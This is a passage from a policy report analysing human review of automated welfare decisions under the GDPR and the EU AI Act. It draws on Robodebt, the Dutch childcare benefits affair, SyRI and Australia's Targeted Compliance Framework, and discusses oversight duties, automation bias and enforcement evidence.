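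The Council of the EU agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* describes the position's provisions on the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft is still a guide to the member states' views on Article 22, though they had five months to revise it.

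Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is backing away from simplifying the GDPR, but it does not single out automated decisions.

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that its political camps were still far apart in early October, and Rudl expects an agreed position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states can negotiate a final text only once Parliament has a position, and the present Article 22 applies until they adopt one. The United Kingdom, which inherited the article when it left the EU, has already replaced it.

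## The EU AI Act: which systems need human oversight and what it must consist of

A decision falls outside GDPR Article 22 if an official plays a large enough part in it, but an agency cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk rules this way. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", because it does not change what the system is for. A model that selects benefit claims for fraud checks can therefore be high-risk, and so need human oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act, even if an official decides every claim.

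The Act has a different gap because it covers only AI. An agency must also check whether the Act lists the system's purpose as high-risk and whether the provider can claim an exemption.

### Is it an AI system?

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules defined solely by people. It includes systems that learn from data and systems that draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded.

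Robodebt was probably not an AI system. Its designers wrote the whole rule, and the computer divided an annual earnings total by a number of fortnights. A lawyer could argue that the program inferred fortnightly earnings from that total, but on that reading nearly every spreadsheet would count as AI, and recital 12 would exclude little.

Toeslagen's model was an AI system because it learned from past applications how to score new ones. Copying the resulting points into an ordinary program would probably not have changed that, since the points would still have come from those past applications.

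SyRI is harder to classify. The State told the court that it was a simple decision tree. A person can draw such a tree by hand or a computer can derive it from data, and only the second kind is clearly AI. Because the State kept the model secret, people outside the government cannot tell which kind it was.

The education agency DUO based its risk profile for student grants on "experience and common sense", so the profile would probably fall outside the Act too, even though it led to far more checks on students with a migration background.

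Excluding fixed rules from the AI Act can be defended. Anyone who sees a fixed rule can understand it and challenge it in court, whereas even the owner of a model with hundreds of decision trees may not understand how it works. Social security law and the GDPR also still apply to fixed rules. But Robodebt's recipients did not see the rule, because the debt notices left out the calculation, and it took years for a court to declare averaging unlawful. The exclusion is also odd because DHS would have taken on the Act's duties only if it had replaced averaging with a model trained on real payroll records, which might well have estimated fortnightly pay more accurately.

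### Does the Act list the purpose as high-risk?

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Point 5(a) covers AI systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

The European Commission counts unemployment, housing and family benefits and childcare as essential, but not tax remission. The tax authority paid the Dutch childcare benefit, but parents claimed it as a benefit, so the exclusion should not apply to it. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to Toeslagen's model, an AI system checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a case handler to take over. The Commission classifies the system as high-risk because a flag can lead to further scrutiny, delay or suspension of the benefit. The Hague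 District Court said roughly the same about SyRI's risk reports, while the Dutch government argued the opposite, that a flag decides nothing.

SyRI mostly searched for people already receiving government support, not for suspicious new applications, but the Commission interprets evaluating eligibility to include later checks that may lead to a demand for repayment. A separate foundation linked the records, which makes no difference because it did so on the government's behalf. SyRI also had purposes outside point 5(a), such as finding tax fraud, but one listed purpose is enough.

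An agency also could not avoid point 5(a) by calling its model a fraud detector. *Essential Services Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes an exception for systems that mainly detect financial fraud, but that exception applies to the separate category for credit scoring.

### Can the provider claim an exemption?

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it does one of four things:

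- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of work a person has already completed;
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, though it must document its reasoning and register the system.

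The European Commission would reject a claim by Toeslagen that its model only prepared the official's work. It accepts that a system is preparatory if it supplies general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it evaluates the case. The draft guidelines also exclude systems that merely recommend who should handle an application. Toeslagen's model did more than that because it chose files by estimating whether the claim was wrong, although Toeslagen might have argued otherwise since officials received a citizen service number and no score.

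The exemption never covers a listed system that profiles people, as the GDPR defines profiling. The Commission gives the example of a customs system that scores shipping containers, which does not profile anyone. A model that scores parents by household and nationality clearly does, as does one that looks for likely fraudsters among a district's residents.

| Question | Robodebt | Toeslagen's model | SyRI |
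|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an AI system? | Probably not, since people wrote the whole rule | Yes, since it learned from past applications | Unclear, since the State kept the model secret |
| Does point 5(a) cover its purpose? | Yes, reclaiming benefits | Yes, flagging claims for checks | Yes, as far as it concerned benefits |
| Could the provider claim an exemption? | No, since the system calculated the debt itself | No, since it profiled parents | No, since it profiled residents |
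| Would Article 14 apply? | Probably not | Yes | Only if it is an AI system |

The exemption matters more for software that helps an official read a file. The European Commission would exempt a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age, but not one that answers legal questions about that applicant's claim. It would also exempt a tool that summarises medical reports, provided that the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding. That condition is hard to meet, because an official with a full caseload uses the summary to avoid reading the reports.

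Laux and Ruschemeier had criticised Article 6(3) for this weakness before the draft guidelines appeared. They argue that people can rely too heavily on a system meant only to support them, but that once a provider has exempted the system, Article 14 no longer applies, including its clause on automation bias. No authority checks the exemption beforehand. The Commission's draft partly answers the criticism by reading the exemptions narrowly and not letting a provider claim one simply by adding a human. For summaries, however, the draft still relies on the official's diligence.

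### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider to build the system, and supply it to the deployer, so that people can oversee it effectively. Some safeguards belong in the software, and the provider may identify others for the deployer to put in place, such as a procedure for doubtful cases. An agency that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, as Toeslagen did, has the duties of both provider and deployer.

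The text published by the European Commission lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". To test them against Robodebt, suppose DHS had changed only its method of estimating fortnightly earnings, using a trained model so that the Act applied.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies. Under this rule, DHS would have had to explain to its staff that an annual pay figure cannot show when someone worked. That would have helped new staff, but experienced staff already knew this and lacked the power to act on it. At Toeslagen, proper monitoring would have meant regularly comparing the people the model selected with those it did not, which the agency did only in the model's last month. SyRI's analysts received only the hits, so they could not have noticed people the model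 wrongly failed to flag. A regulator could reasonably find that they could not monitor the system under this design.

Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement would have changed little in any of the three cases. Robodebt staff distrusted the calculation but could not override it. Most Toeslagen officials never saw a score, so they could not have trusted it too much. SyRI's analysts may have followed the model too readily, but nobody outside could see how they worked.

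The duty to let overseers interpret the output fits the Dutch failure best, because Toeslagen's officials could not see the indicators behind a score, including nationality. But this duty applies only to the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" under Article 14, and the deployer chooses them. Toeslagen could have assigned oversight to data analysts and shown them the indicators, but still sent the claims officials only a service number. The analysts might have caught the discrimination, but an official handling a parent's claim would still not have known what to ask the parent about.

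Robodebt's most obvious failure was that staff could not override the system. Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to disregard or reverse the output "in any particular situation", so an official could have cancelled a debt after hearing that the recipient had worked for only half the year. This power would have helped the Dutch mother much less. The model selected her file for a check, and an official who disregarded that selection might have spared her the check. Once the check had begun, the demand for €12,000 came from the agency's reading of the benefits law, not from the model. SyRI's analysts could already discard hits, so the duty would have added little there.

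Finally, overseers must be able to interrupt the system so that it halts "in a safe state". DHS evidently could stop its online system, since it paused it in January 2017 before restarting it. Article 14 requires that someone can stop a system but does not say when they must. Article 26 obliges a deployer to suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. In Robodebt, the people who could have made that judgement had already received legal warnings and carried on. The words "safe state" could matter more than they seem to in a benefits office, because stopping a program while thousands of payments are on hold is not safe for people who need the money for rent.

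None of the five requires the overseer to contact the person concerned or obtain a document. A telephone call or a payroll record resolved many of the cases in which reviewers found errors, but an agency could comply with Article 14 without making such a call or obtaining such a record.

### What the deployer owes its own staff

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This names two of the five conditions for meaningful review, competence and authority. The third, information, has to come mainly from the provider. The fourth, time, is missing unless it counts as support. The fifth is independence, and nothing requires the overseer to be independent of the agency's savings target.

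Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for not specifying how long oversight should last. They also warn that explanations, which are supposed to help overseers, can make them rely more on the system. An agency could therefore comply by giving staff impressive explanations and very little time to question them.

"Support" could prove the most useful word in Article 26(2). Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should interpret Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also address automation bias wherever they control its causes. Workload is one of those causes. If a court agreed, an agency that gave each counsellor 234 people and five minutes per interview, as in Poland, would struggle to show that it had supported them. But Article 26(2) does not mention workload, and an agency could reply that support means a manual and a helpdesk.

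Article 26(2) would have required DHS to give its staff authority over the output, which they lacked. Toeslagen's position would have been easier to defend, because its officials could approve a claim the model had flagged as suspicious. That may be all the authority the article requires, since the power to recover €48 instead of €12,000 concerns the benefit and not the AI system.

It is not clear whose staff the duty would have covered in the case of SyRI. The ministry ran the system and would presumably count as a deployer, so the duty would reach the analysts who checked the hits. A municipal investigator who later visited someone's home had only a report. A deployer must be using the system "under its authority". If the municipality was not, the Act would not have entitled the investigator to any training in how the model worked or how often it was wrong.

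### The two-person check

For remote biometric identification systems, Article 14(5) also requires two people to confirm each match separately. These systems identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. A passport gate that checks whether a traveller matches her own passport is not such a system.

Recital 73 justifies the stricter rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. The European Commission classes these systems as high-risk because their errors can discriminate, and because people who feel watched may stop exercising their freedoms. Apart from the feeling of being watched, these concerns largely apply to benefit fraud models too, whose errors can discriminate and deprive a family of its income. A more practical reason for the difference may be that matches are easier to check. Two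 people can look at the same two pictures and decide whether a match is right, while the reviewer of a fraud score may need weeks of correspondence to find out whether the prediction was justified.

A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms 20 out of 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only about 4 of the 100, and the deployer cannot act on the other 96. If both misjudge the same 20 because the photographs are blurred, both will confirm all 20.

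In a benefits office, a second official with access to the payslips might notice a misplaced decimal point that the first one missed. If neither can see the payslips, they will probably make the same mistake. A second check also takes staff time, so an agency that required one without hiring more staff would cut the time each official has per debt from the 96 seconds in the earlier example to 48.

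A two-person rule could be useful for benefit decisions that depend on disputed facts, such as an accusation of fraud, where each reviewer can examine the evidence. It would have done little to prevent the main failures in Robodebt or the childcare benefits affair, because the second official would have followed the same instructions as the first.

### Being aware of automation bias and preventing it

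Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The wording was already in the Commission's draft of April 2021, and they found almost nothing in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only this bias. An overseer may equally be prone to others, such as looking for evidence that confirms a suspicion or distrusting the computer when it is right.

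They object mainly to the wording of the provider's duty, which is to enable overseers "to remain aware" of a tendency to rely too much on the output. People can be aware of this tendency and still give in to it, especially late in the day with many files left to review. Some measures that reduce the bias, such as a lighter workload, also do not make anyone more aware of it.

A provider could therefore read the duty as a duty to warn, and try to meet it with a paragraph about automation bias in the manual and perhaps a reminder on the login screen. The words "enabled" and "as appropriate and proportionate" give this reading some support. It is also somewhat fair, since a software company can control its interface but not whether a benefits agency gives staff only five minutes per case.

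Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading. Article 14 begins by requiring that people can oversee the system "effectively", so they would judge the awareness measures by whether they make automation bias less likely. Their reading fits the article's purpose better, because a warning that nobody heeds does not make oversight effective. But until a court rules on the point, a provider can defend the narrower reading.

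The broader reading would also be difficult to enforce. Nobody can observe awareness directly, and one wrong decision does not prove that the official trusted the computer too much, because she might have misread a payslip. To show a bias, an investigator usually needs many decisions and some idea of what the right ones would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier illustrate the difficulty of knowing the right decisions with a recruitment system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so that the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's. If the provider has set a minimum of 80 per cent, the result is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer's overseer may decide that the process was fair, and a court applying discrimination law might disagree with both.

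For now, they expect such cases to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions overseers worked under. An expert might look at the information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions. If the record showed 300 confirmations in a day, each after a few seconds, the expert could judge whether anyone had time to read the files, though could infer little about an official's state of mind.

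The Act might also encourage too much distrust of automated systems. It mentions over-reliance but not unjustified distrust, so a provider could protect itself by designing a system that encourages overseers to reject the output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this omission may reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as people stay in control. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment with recruiters and bankers, participants often ignored good advice. Some of the harm from such errors falls on the person affected. For example, a benefits official who overrides a correct finding of eligibility could leave a family without money.

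### Oversight under the AI Act and automated decisions under the GDPR

Laux and Ruschemeier argue, based on the SCHUFA ruling, that a system with proper oversight under the AI Act can still make solely automated decisions under the GDPR. In that ruling, the EU Court of Justice asked how strongly the final decision drew on the score, whereas Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern the system's design and the people assigned to oversee it. An agency can train its officials, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and they may still follow nearly every score. The score could then be an automated decision, and the agency would need a law that authorises it.

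The EU's data protection authorities took a more hopeful view in their 2021 comments on the draft AI Act. Laux and Ruschemeier report that the authorities thought qualified human oversight could ensure respect for the right in Article 22. The two positions are compatible if "could" means that oversight sometimes achieves this. An official who has been trained under Article 26(2), reads the evidence and regularly reaches her own conclusion is the sort of reviewer that the GDPR guidelines describe. The agency would have to prove this with evidence of how she reviewed cases, because her training certificate shows only that she was able to review them properly.

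Baum and Laux think a supervisor who can step in may protect people better than an official who approves cases without looking at them. They note that one person can do both jobs, but someone who approves claims all day may lose the distance needed to notice a fault in the system. They therefore suggest several layers of oversight, in which one person watches individual decisions, another looks for patterns across many of them, and a third checks compliance with the rules.

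This would have suited Toeslagen, where a separate team comparing groups every month could have seen that the model over-selected foreign parents. Baum and Laux's account also shows that such oversight might do little for an individual. They accept a weekly audit as a form of correction, but observe that it changes the system's future behaviour, not the decision it has already made. If an agency discovers on Friday that its program misreads decimal points, people who claim next month will benefit, but somebody still needs to reopen the case of the woman who received a demand for €600 on Monday.

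Article 14's power to override "in any particular situation" suggests that lawmakers wanted more than periodic audits, at least where an overseer can still change the result. But the article does not oblige anyone to look for cases in which to use that power. The AI Act also does not replace the right to contest an automated decision, so a person with a wrong result has to rely on the GDPR, on national appeal procedures and, for an explanation, on Article 86 of the Act.

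### When the duties begin

No benefits agency has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer and postponed them to 2 December 2027. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported on 29 June that the Council had given its final approval. The duties for AI in regulated products, which Annex I covers, apply from 2 August 2028.

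According to McCann FitzGerald, systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt from these rules unless their design changes significantly, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduces a fraud model in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years without the oversight that Article 14 requires. Toeslagen's model selected about 325 childcare applications a month to send to officials, which would come to more than 10,000 over that period.

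A significant change to the design would end this grace period early, and fraud models tend to change. Rotterdam altered the variables in its model four times in about four years. If such a revision counts as significant, the agency would have to comply from then on. A rule meant to give agencies time might therefore lead some of them to postpone needed corrections.

Agencies also have little official guidance on what good oversight looks like. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write harmonised standards for the Act. A provider that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the legal requirement it covers. The standards were still in development in 2025, when Laux and Ruschemeier argued that the one on human oversight should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep up with it.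 The most reliable method would be to test each oversight arrangement with real people and known errors, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose the cost on every high-risk system. A checklist approved by psychologists would be cheaper, but an agency could complete it and still overload its staff.

The Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk systems are also late. They were due by 2 February 2026 and appeared in May, as a draft (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The consultation was due to end on 23 July, a month later than first announced (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The draft helps an agency decide whether its fraud model is high-risk. It does not explain how much time an overseer needs or what support she must have, which the Commission has left to separate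 guidance on compliance.

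## Enforcement: finding out whether review took place

Rules for reviewing a case protect people only if someone outside the agency can tell whether officials followed them. The agency holds the files and the instructions, so an outside body usually has to ask for them. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, asked for them in early 2017 when he examined Robodebt. He concluded that the scheme was consistent with the law, but more than two years later the Federal Court declared that it was not.

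### The Ombudsman and the missing advice

The Ombudsman's office opened its investigation in January 2017, after a surge in complaints. On 19 February it asked the Department of Social Services (DSS) for any legal advice it had received on income averaging. DSS had the 2014 advice, which warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Social Security Act, and newer advice that allowed averaging as a last resort. A departmental lawyer thought the request covered both, and the first draft of the reply included both, but DSS sent only the newer advice.

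The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of DSS, had probably made or ordered the change. An assistant emailed her the newer advice at 3:35 pm on 23 February, and she replied 35 minutes later, "Fine to go". Wilson told the commission she could not remember making the change but conceded she probably had.

When the Ombudsman's office asked specifically for the 2014 advice, DSS supplied it on 1 March with an explanation approved by Wilson. According to the explanation, DHS had adjusted its process in response to DSS's concerns, and the 2014 advice was about a different proposal. Both statements were misleading, because both the earlier and later plans averaged the income of people who did not reply.

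The misleading explanation does not fully account for the Ombudsman's conclusion. By 10 March his lawyers had worked out how the averaging operated and written in an appendix to the draft report that the law did not authorise it. Someone removed the appendix before publication, and the commission could not say why. The report published in April found that the system complied with legislative and policy requirements.

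The office's project team explained its approach that July in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*. Meers, Durvasula and colleagues call the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available to DHS". But they also write that averaging could make a debt too high or too low, and that earlier guidelines had allowed it only after officers had tried "every possible means" of getting the actual figures. The team had focused on whether people could understand and use the system. Its criticisms of the letters and the website were justified, but fixing those problems could not make the averaged debts lawful.

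### Corruption findings nine years later

In July 2023, the royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent delegate reopened the matter. After 35 days of private hearings, the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in March 2026 that two of the six had acted corruptly.

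Wilson had intentionally misled, or tried to mislead, the Ombudsman. Mark Withnell, a general manager at DHS, had misled DSS officials in 2015 by telling them the scheme would not use averaging, although he intended averaging to be central to it. The commission cleared two other officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, as well as Kathryn Campbell, the former head of DHS, and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. It accepted that Morrison had relied on his department's assurance that no new legislation was needed.

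The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use key admissions they made during the investigation. Both had already retired. The commission agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of serious maladministration, but pointed out that maladministration is often not corruption.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had made five recommendations about dealing with the Ombudsman.

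| Recommendation | What it asks for | What it might have changed in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 21.1 | A legal duty on agency heads and staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman | Leaving out the 2014 advice could have breached that duty |
| 21.2 | A power to obtain information like the Auditor-General's | The office might have obtained DSS's own records of the 2015 discussions |
| 21.3 | Oversight of an agency's replies by its legal division | The lawyer who wanted to send both advices would have had more say |
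| 21.4 | A log of the Ombudsman's communications with the agency | A clear record of what officials told the office at meetings |
| 21.5 | Powers to refer matters to the new review tribunal | Little, since this mainly carries existing powers over to a new body |

The government told the anti-corruption commission in February 2026 that it had implemented all five. These changes should make it harder for a department to mislead the Ombudsman, but they would not have kept the appendix in his report. An ombudsman who had to publish his office's legal analysis, or explain why he disagreed with it, would have found it harder to clear the scheme.

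### The Dutch fines

The Dutch data protection authority found violations and imposed fines, but only after the practices had ended. In December 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality in childcare benefit cases. In April 2022 it fined the tax authority again, this time over its fraud blacklist. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022) reports that the list broke privacy law in six ways and covered 270,000 people.

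| Practice | Began | Ended | Fine | Time from start to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality in the risk model | 2013 | October 2018 | €2.75 million, December 2021 | More than 8 years |
| Fraud blacklist | 2001, in its first form | Early 2020 | €3.7 million, April 2022 | About 21 years |

The two fines add up to €6.45 million, less than 0.4 per cent of the compensation the Dutch state has since paid to parents. The finance ministry paid the blacklist fine into the treasury, so the money stayed within the state. A spokesman for the regulator defended the fine as a way of showing what the law allows, and other agencies can learn from it. But a parent whom the model selected in 2014 would have gained much more from an order that year to stop using nationality.

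### Evidence that a review was real

An inspector cannot know what an official was thinking, but can examine the conditions in which she worked and the decisions she made.

| Evidence | Sign of nominal review | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Officials confirm debts within seconds | A file may stay open while the official does something else |
| Information on screen | The payslips or the reasons for a score are missing | Officials may not open the documents they have |
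| Recorded reasons | The same sentence appears in hundreds of files | Software can write varied reasons that no official has considered |
| Override rate by reviewer | One official changes nothing while colleagues with similar cases change many | Managers can encourage or discourage overrides |
| Planted test cases | Officials confirm invented cases that contain obvious errors | Staff may recognise the test |
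| Re-examination of a random sample | A fresh look at the evidence overturns many confirmed decisions | Examiners may follow the same faulty instructions |

The agency's computers already hold much of the information needed for the first four checks. These checks can show that nobody had time to read a file, but not that a review that looked careful reached the right answer. Override rates are also hard to compare between officials if one of them gets all the difficult cases, so an agency that wants to use these rates should assign cases at random.

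A planted case might contain a payslip with a misplaced decimal point. An official who normally catches four out of five such errors would miss all of them in only about one in 3,000 five-case tests, so even a test this small can identify someone who is not looking. The agency must invent the claimant and make sure that no real person receives a demand.

Estimating how many people are still affected by a wrong decision requires a random sample. Suppose a computer makes 10,000 decisions and 2,000 are wrong. If reviewers correctly change 100 of them, 1,900 wrong decisions remain.

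- Wrong decisions by the computer: 2,000
- Wrong decisions corrected: 100
- Decisions left standing: 9,900, of which 1,900 are wrong
- Error rate after review: 1,900 ÷ 9,900 = 19.2 per cent

An inspector picks 200 of the 9,900 standing decisions at random and has someone decide each case again from the evidence. She should find about 38 errors. The usual 95 per cent margin on the error rate is 1.96 × √(0.192 × 0.808 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. If she does find 38 errors, probably between 13.5 and 24.5 per cent of the standing decisions are wrong. Even the lower figure means that more than 1,300 people have a wrong decision.

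If reviewers in another office with the same override rate had caught every error, the inspector would have found none in her 200 files, and could have concluded that the true error rate was probably below 1.5 per cent. At an hour per file, the sample would take one person five weeks. Halving the margin of error would require 800 files. The inspector would also learn little about any one official if 40 of them made the decisions, since she would see only about five cases from each. Planted cases are a better way to check individual officials.

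The people who re-examine the cases need access to new evidence and must apply the law independently of the agency. For a sample of Robodebt cases, they would have had to obtain payroll records from employers.

### Who can inspect an agency in the EU

Data protection authorities enforce Article 22 of the GDPR. They can demand documents, enter an agency's premises and order it to stop processing data. The GDPR also requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the agency has to show how an official reviewed a file, and the regulator does not have to prove that the official never read it.

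Market surveillance authorities enforce the AI Act. The name comes from product safety law, where such bodies check goods on sale. Under the Act, the authorities can obtain a high-risk system's technical documentation and training data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. Anyone with reason to believe that an organisation has broken the Act can complain to them.

Under Article 77 of the Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain a high-risk system's documentation. If the documentation does not show whether someone has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system. For Toeslagen's model, a tester could have changed only the nationality in a set of applications and compared the scores. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these bodies request the documents through the market surveillance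 authority, but they would still need to know that the system exists.

Registration should help with that. A public authority must register its use of a listed high-risk system in an EU database, and the entries for benefit systems are public. Before first using the system, the authority must also assess its effect on fundamental rights under Article 27. The assessment must describe whom the system will affect, how it might harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the authority will do if something goes wrong. The market surveillance authority receives the results but does not have to approve them, so an agency could describe excellent oversight and then give its staff 96 seconds per file. An inspector could still use the assessment later to compare the oversight it describes with the time stamps.

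The AI Act's logging rules give limited help in checking whether review took place. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and deployers must normally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the Act requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification. A benefits model's log might show when it produced a score but not who looked at the score or for how long. Six months is also short for a benefits dispute, since the court cases that ended Robodebt came more than three years after the scheme began. An agency that wants to prove its reviews were real should record them separately and keep those records until the deadline for disputing a decision has passed.

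The AI Act and the GDPR both let each member state decide how far regulators may fine public authorities, so a ministry might face a fine in one country and only an order in another. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million, or more for large companies, when deployers break their duties under Article 26. The Article 27 duty to carry out an impact assessment isn't on the list of duties subject to these fines, so member states have to set the penalties for a missing assessment themselves.

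Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook summer calls to action* (2026) describes the 2026 changes to the AI Act as "targeted amendments" with a revised timetable. The delay is the most important change for enforcement, because the data protection authority is the main regulator that can act against a benefits model until the delayed duties begin in December 2027, or in August 2030 for most older public systems.

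### Who would have found the faults, and when

If all these rules had applied from the beginning, someone could have found most of the faults years earlier. The last column of the table is a best case, in which the regulator knows about the system, has enough staff and asks the right question.

| Fault | Who exposed it, and when | Who might have found it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt's averaging | Tribunal members from 2017; the Federal Court in 2019 | A data protection authority that checked a sample during the limited release in 2016 |
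| Nationality in Toeslagen's model | The data protection authority in 2020 | An equality body that read the model's documentation in 2013 |
| Toeslagen's all-or-nothing demands | The Council of State in 2019; the parliamentary inquiry in 2020 | An ombudsman or a court, from the first complaints |
| SyRI's missing safeguards | The Hague District Court in 2020 | A data protection authority, before the first project |

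A regulator would probably have noticed Robodebt only when complaints surged around the end of 2016. The authorities under the AI Act could not have helped, because Robodebt used fixed rules rather than AI. They might have inspected SyRI's secret model if it was AI, but the Dutch parliament had written SyRI's weak safeguards into law, and a regulator cannot strike down legislation. The all-or-nothing demands in the childcare benefits affair would be the hardest for technical supervision to catch, because they came from the agency's reading of the law and would have looked correct to anyone who shared that reading.

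A regulator with the power to investigate may also use it late. The Dutch data protection authority published its findings on nationality seven years after Toeslagen introduced the model.

### The Targeted Compliance Framework

Australia is now restarting a partly automated system of welfare penalties that it had paused because of legal and technical faults. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, unemployed people must complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Private employment companies usually set these tasks and report people who miss them. Someone who repeatedly misses them enters a "Penalty Zone", where a third failure without a reasonable excuse can stop their payment for at least four weeks.

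Until April 2022, the law required officials to reduce or cancel the payment if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), neither the software nor officials' practice changed. An official recorded that there was no excuse, and the computer immediately cancelled the payment. The payments of 964 people were unlawfully cancelled this way before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paused these cancellations in July 2024.

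The officials did check what the employment companies reported. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that they investigated 18,170 reported failures in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27 per cent after speaking to the person, often because the person had a medical condition or was confused about what they had to do. The officials were asking whether the person had an excuse, but nobody asked whether cancelling the payment was the right response. An inspector who looked only at the override rate might have missed this and thought the review was working well.

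The agencies' quality checks missed this because both agencies assumed the automated cancellations were lawful. Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on something else. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024, paused the cancellations that July and told the Commonwealth Ombudsman in late November. The Ombudsman thought DEWR should have acted on the draft advice immediately, and that by waiting it had made job seekers bear the risk.

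Two other software errors kept some people in the Penalty Zone too long, affecting 1,165 job seekers, and DEWR's repairs caused a third that affected 73. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte concluded that it could not give assurance about the decisions the system produced. By then, DEWR had paused several other penalties.

DEWR also had data that could have led it to look more closely at the employment companies. Its own checks removed almost one in five of the failures that the companies had recorded against people at certain stages of the process. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could not establish how the department used such figures. When the department lacked the data to rate a company on a measure, it rated the company "moderate", which meant that the company met expectations.

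The department resumed two of the paused penalties on 26 October 2026, according to DEWR. It can again cancel the payments of people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to, and suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work. It expects to resume the others in early 2027.

The department's secretary set out the reasons in August in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026). He argued that DEWR is responsible for operating the system Parliament enacted, and that its work on the framework helps connect people with jobs. He made the October restart conditional on successful tests, software changes and better guidance for decision-makers. For the penalties that remain paused, he promised human involvement in key parts of the decision and the use of discretion where the law requires it. The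 Point (2026) reported that the government has announced A$44 million for the framework, largely for "human decision-makers".

Five organisations that sit on DEWR's own reference group want the government to abolish the framework. In a joint statement, *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026), they say the department has not shown how it will prevent more unlawful decisions. They add that more than 80,000 payments were cancelled under these rules in a single year before the pause, and that people routinely wait over three hours on the department's helpline. One of the five, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people had their payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's count of 964 is much narrower because it covers only people who lost payments under one provision.

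The critics also object that the Digital Protections Framework is not in place. In 2022, Parliament required this set of safeguards for automated employment services, but it is still a draft. The Antipoverty Centre says in *Today harsh Centrelink penalties return* (2026) that the resumed rules allow the government to cancel payments without human oversight.

DEWR has done more than DHS did with Robodebt, since it kept some cancellations paused for more than two years and made resuming them depend on tests. But its earlier quality checks also seemed satisfactory until outside lawyers looked at the law, so critics have good reason to ask for evidence and not just assurances. An outside body could take a random sample of 200 cancellations from November and check whether each person received the notice, why they did not reconnect, and whether an official considered the case wherever the law required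 it.

The checkers would have to talk to the people concerned. In a separate set of assessments in mid-2024, Services Australia found that 51 per cent of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the requirements in their job plans. In 60 per cent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had only just disclosed.

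## Wording a duty of human review: the choices and existing models

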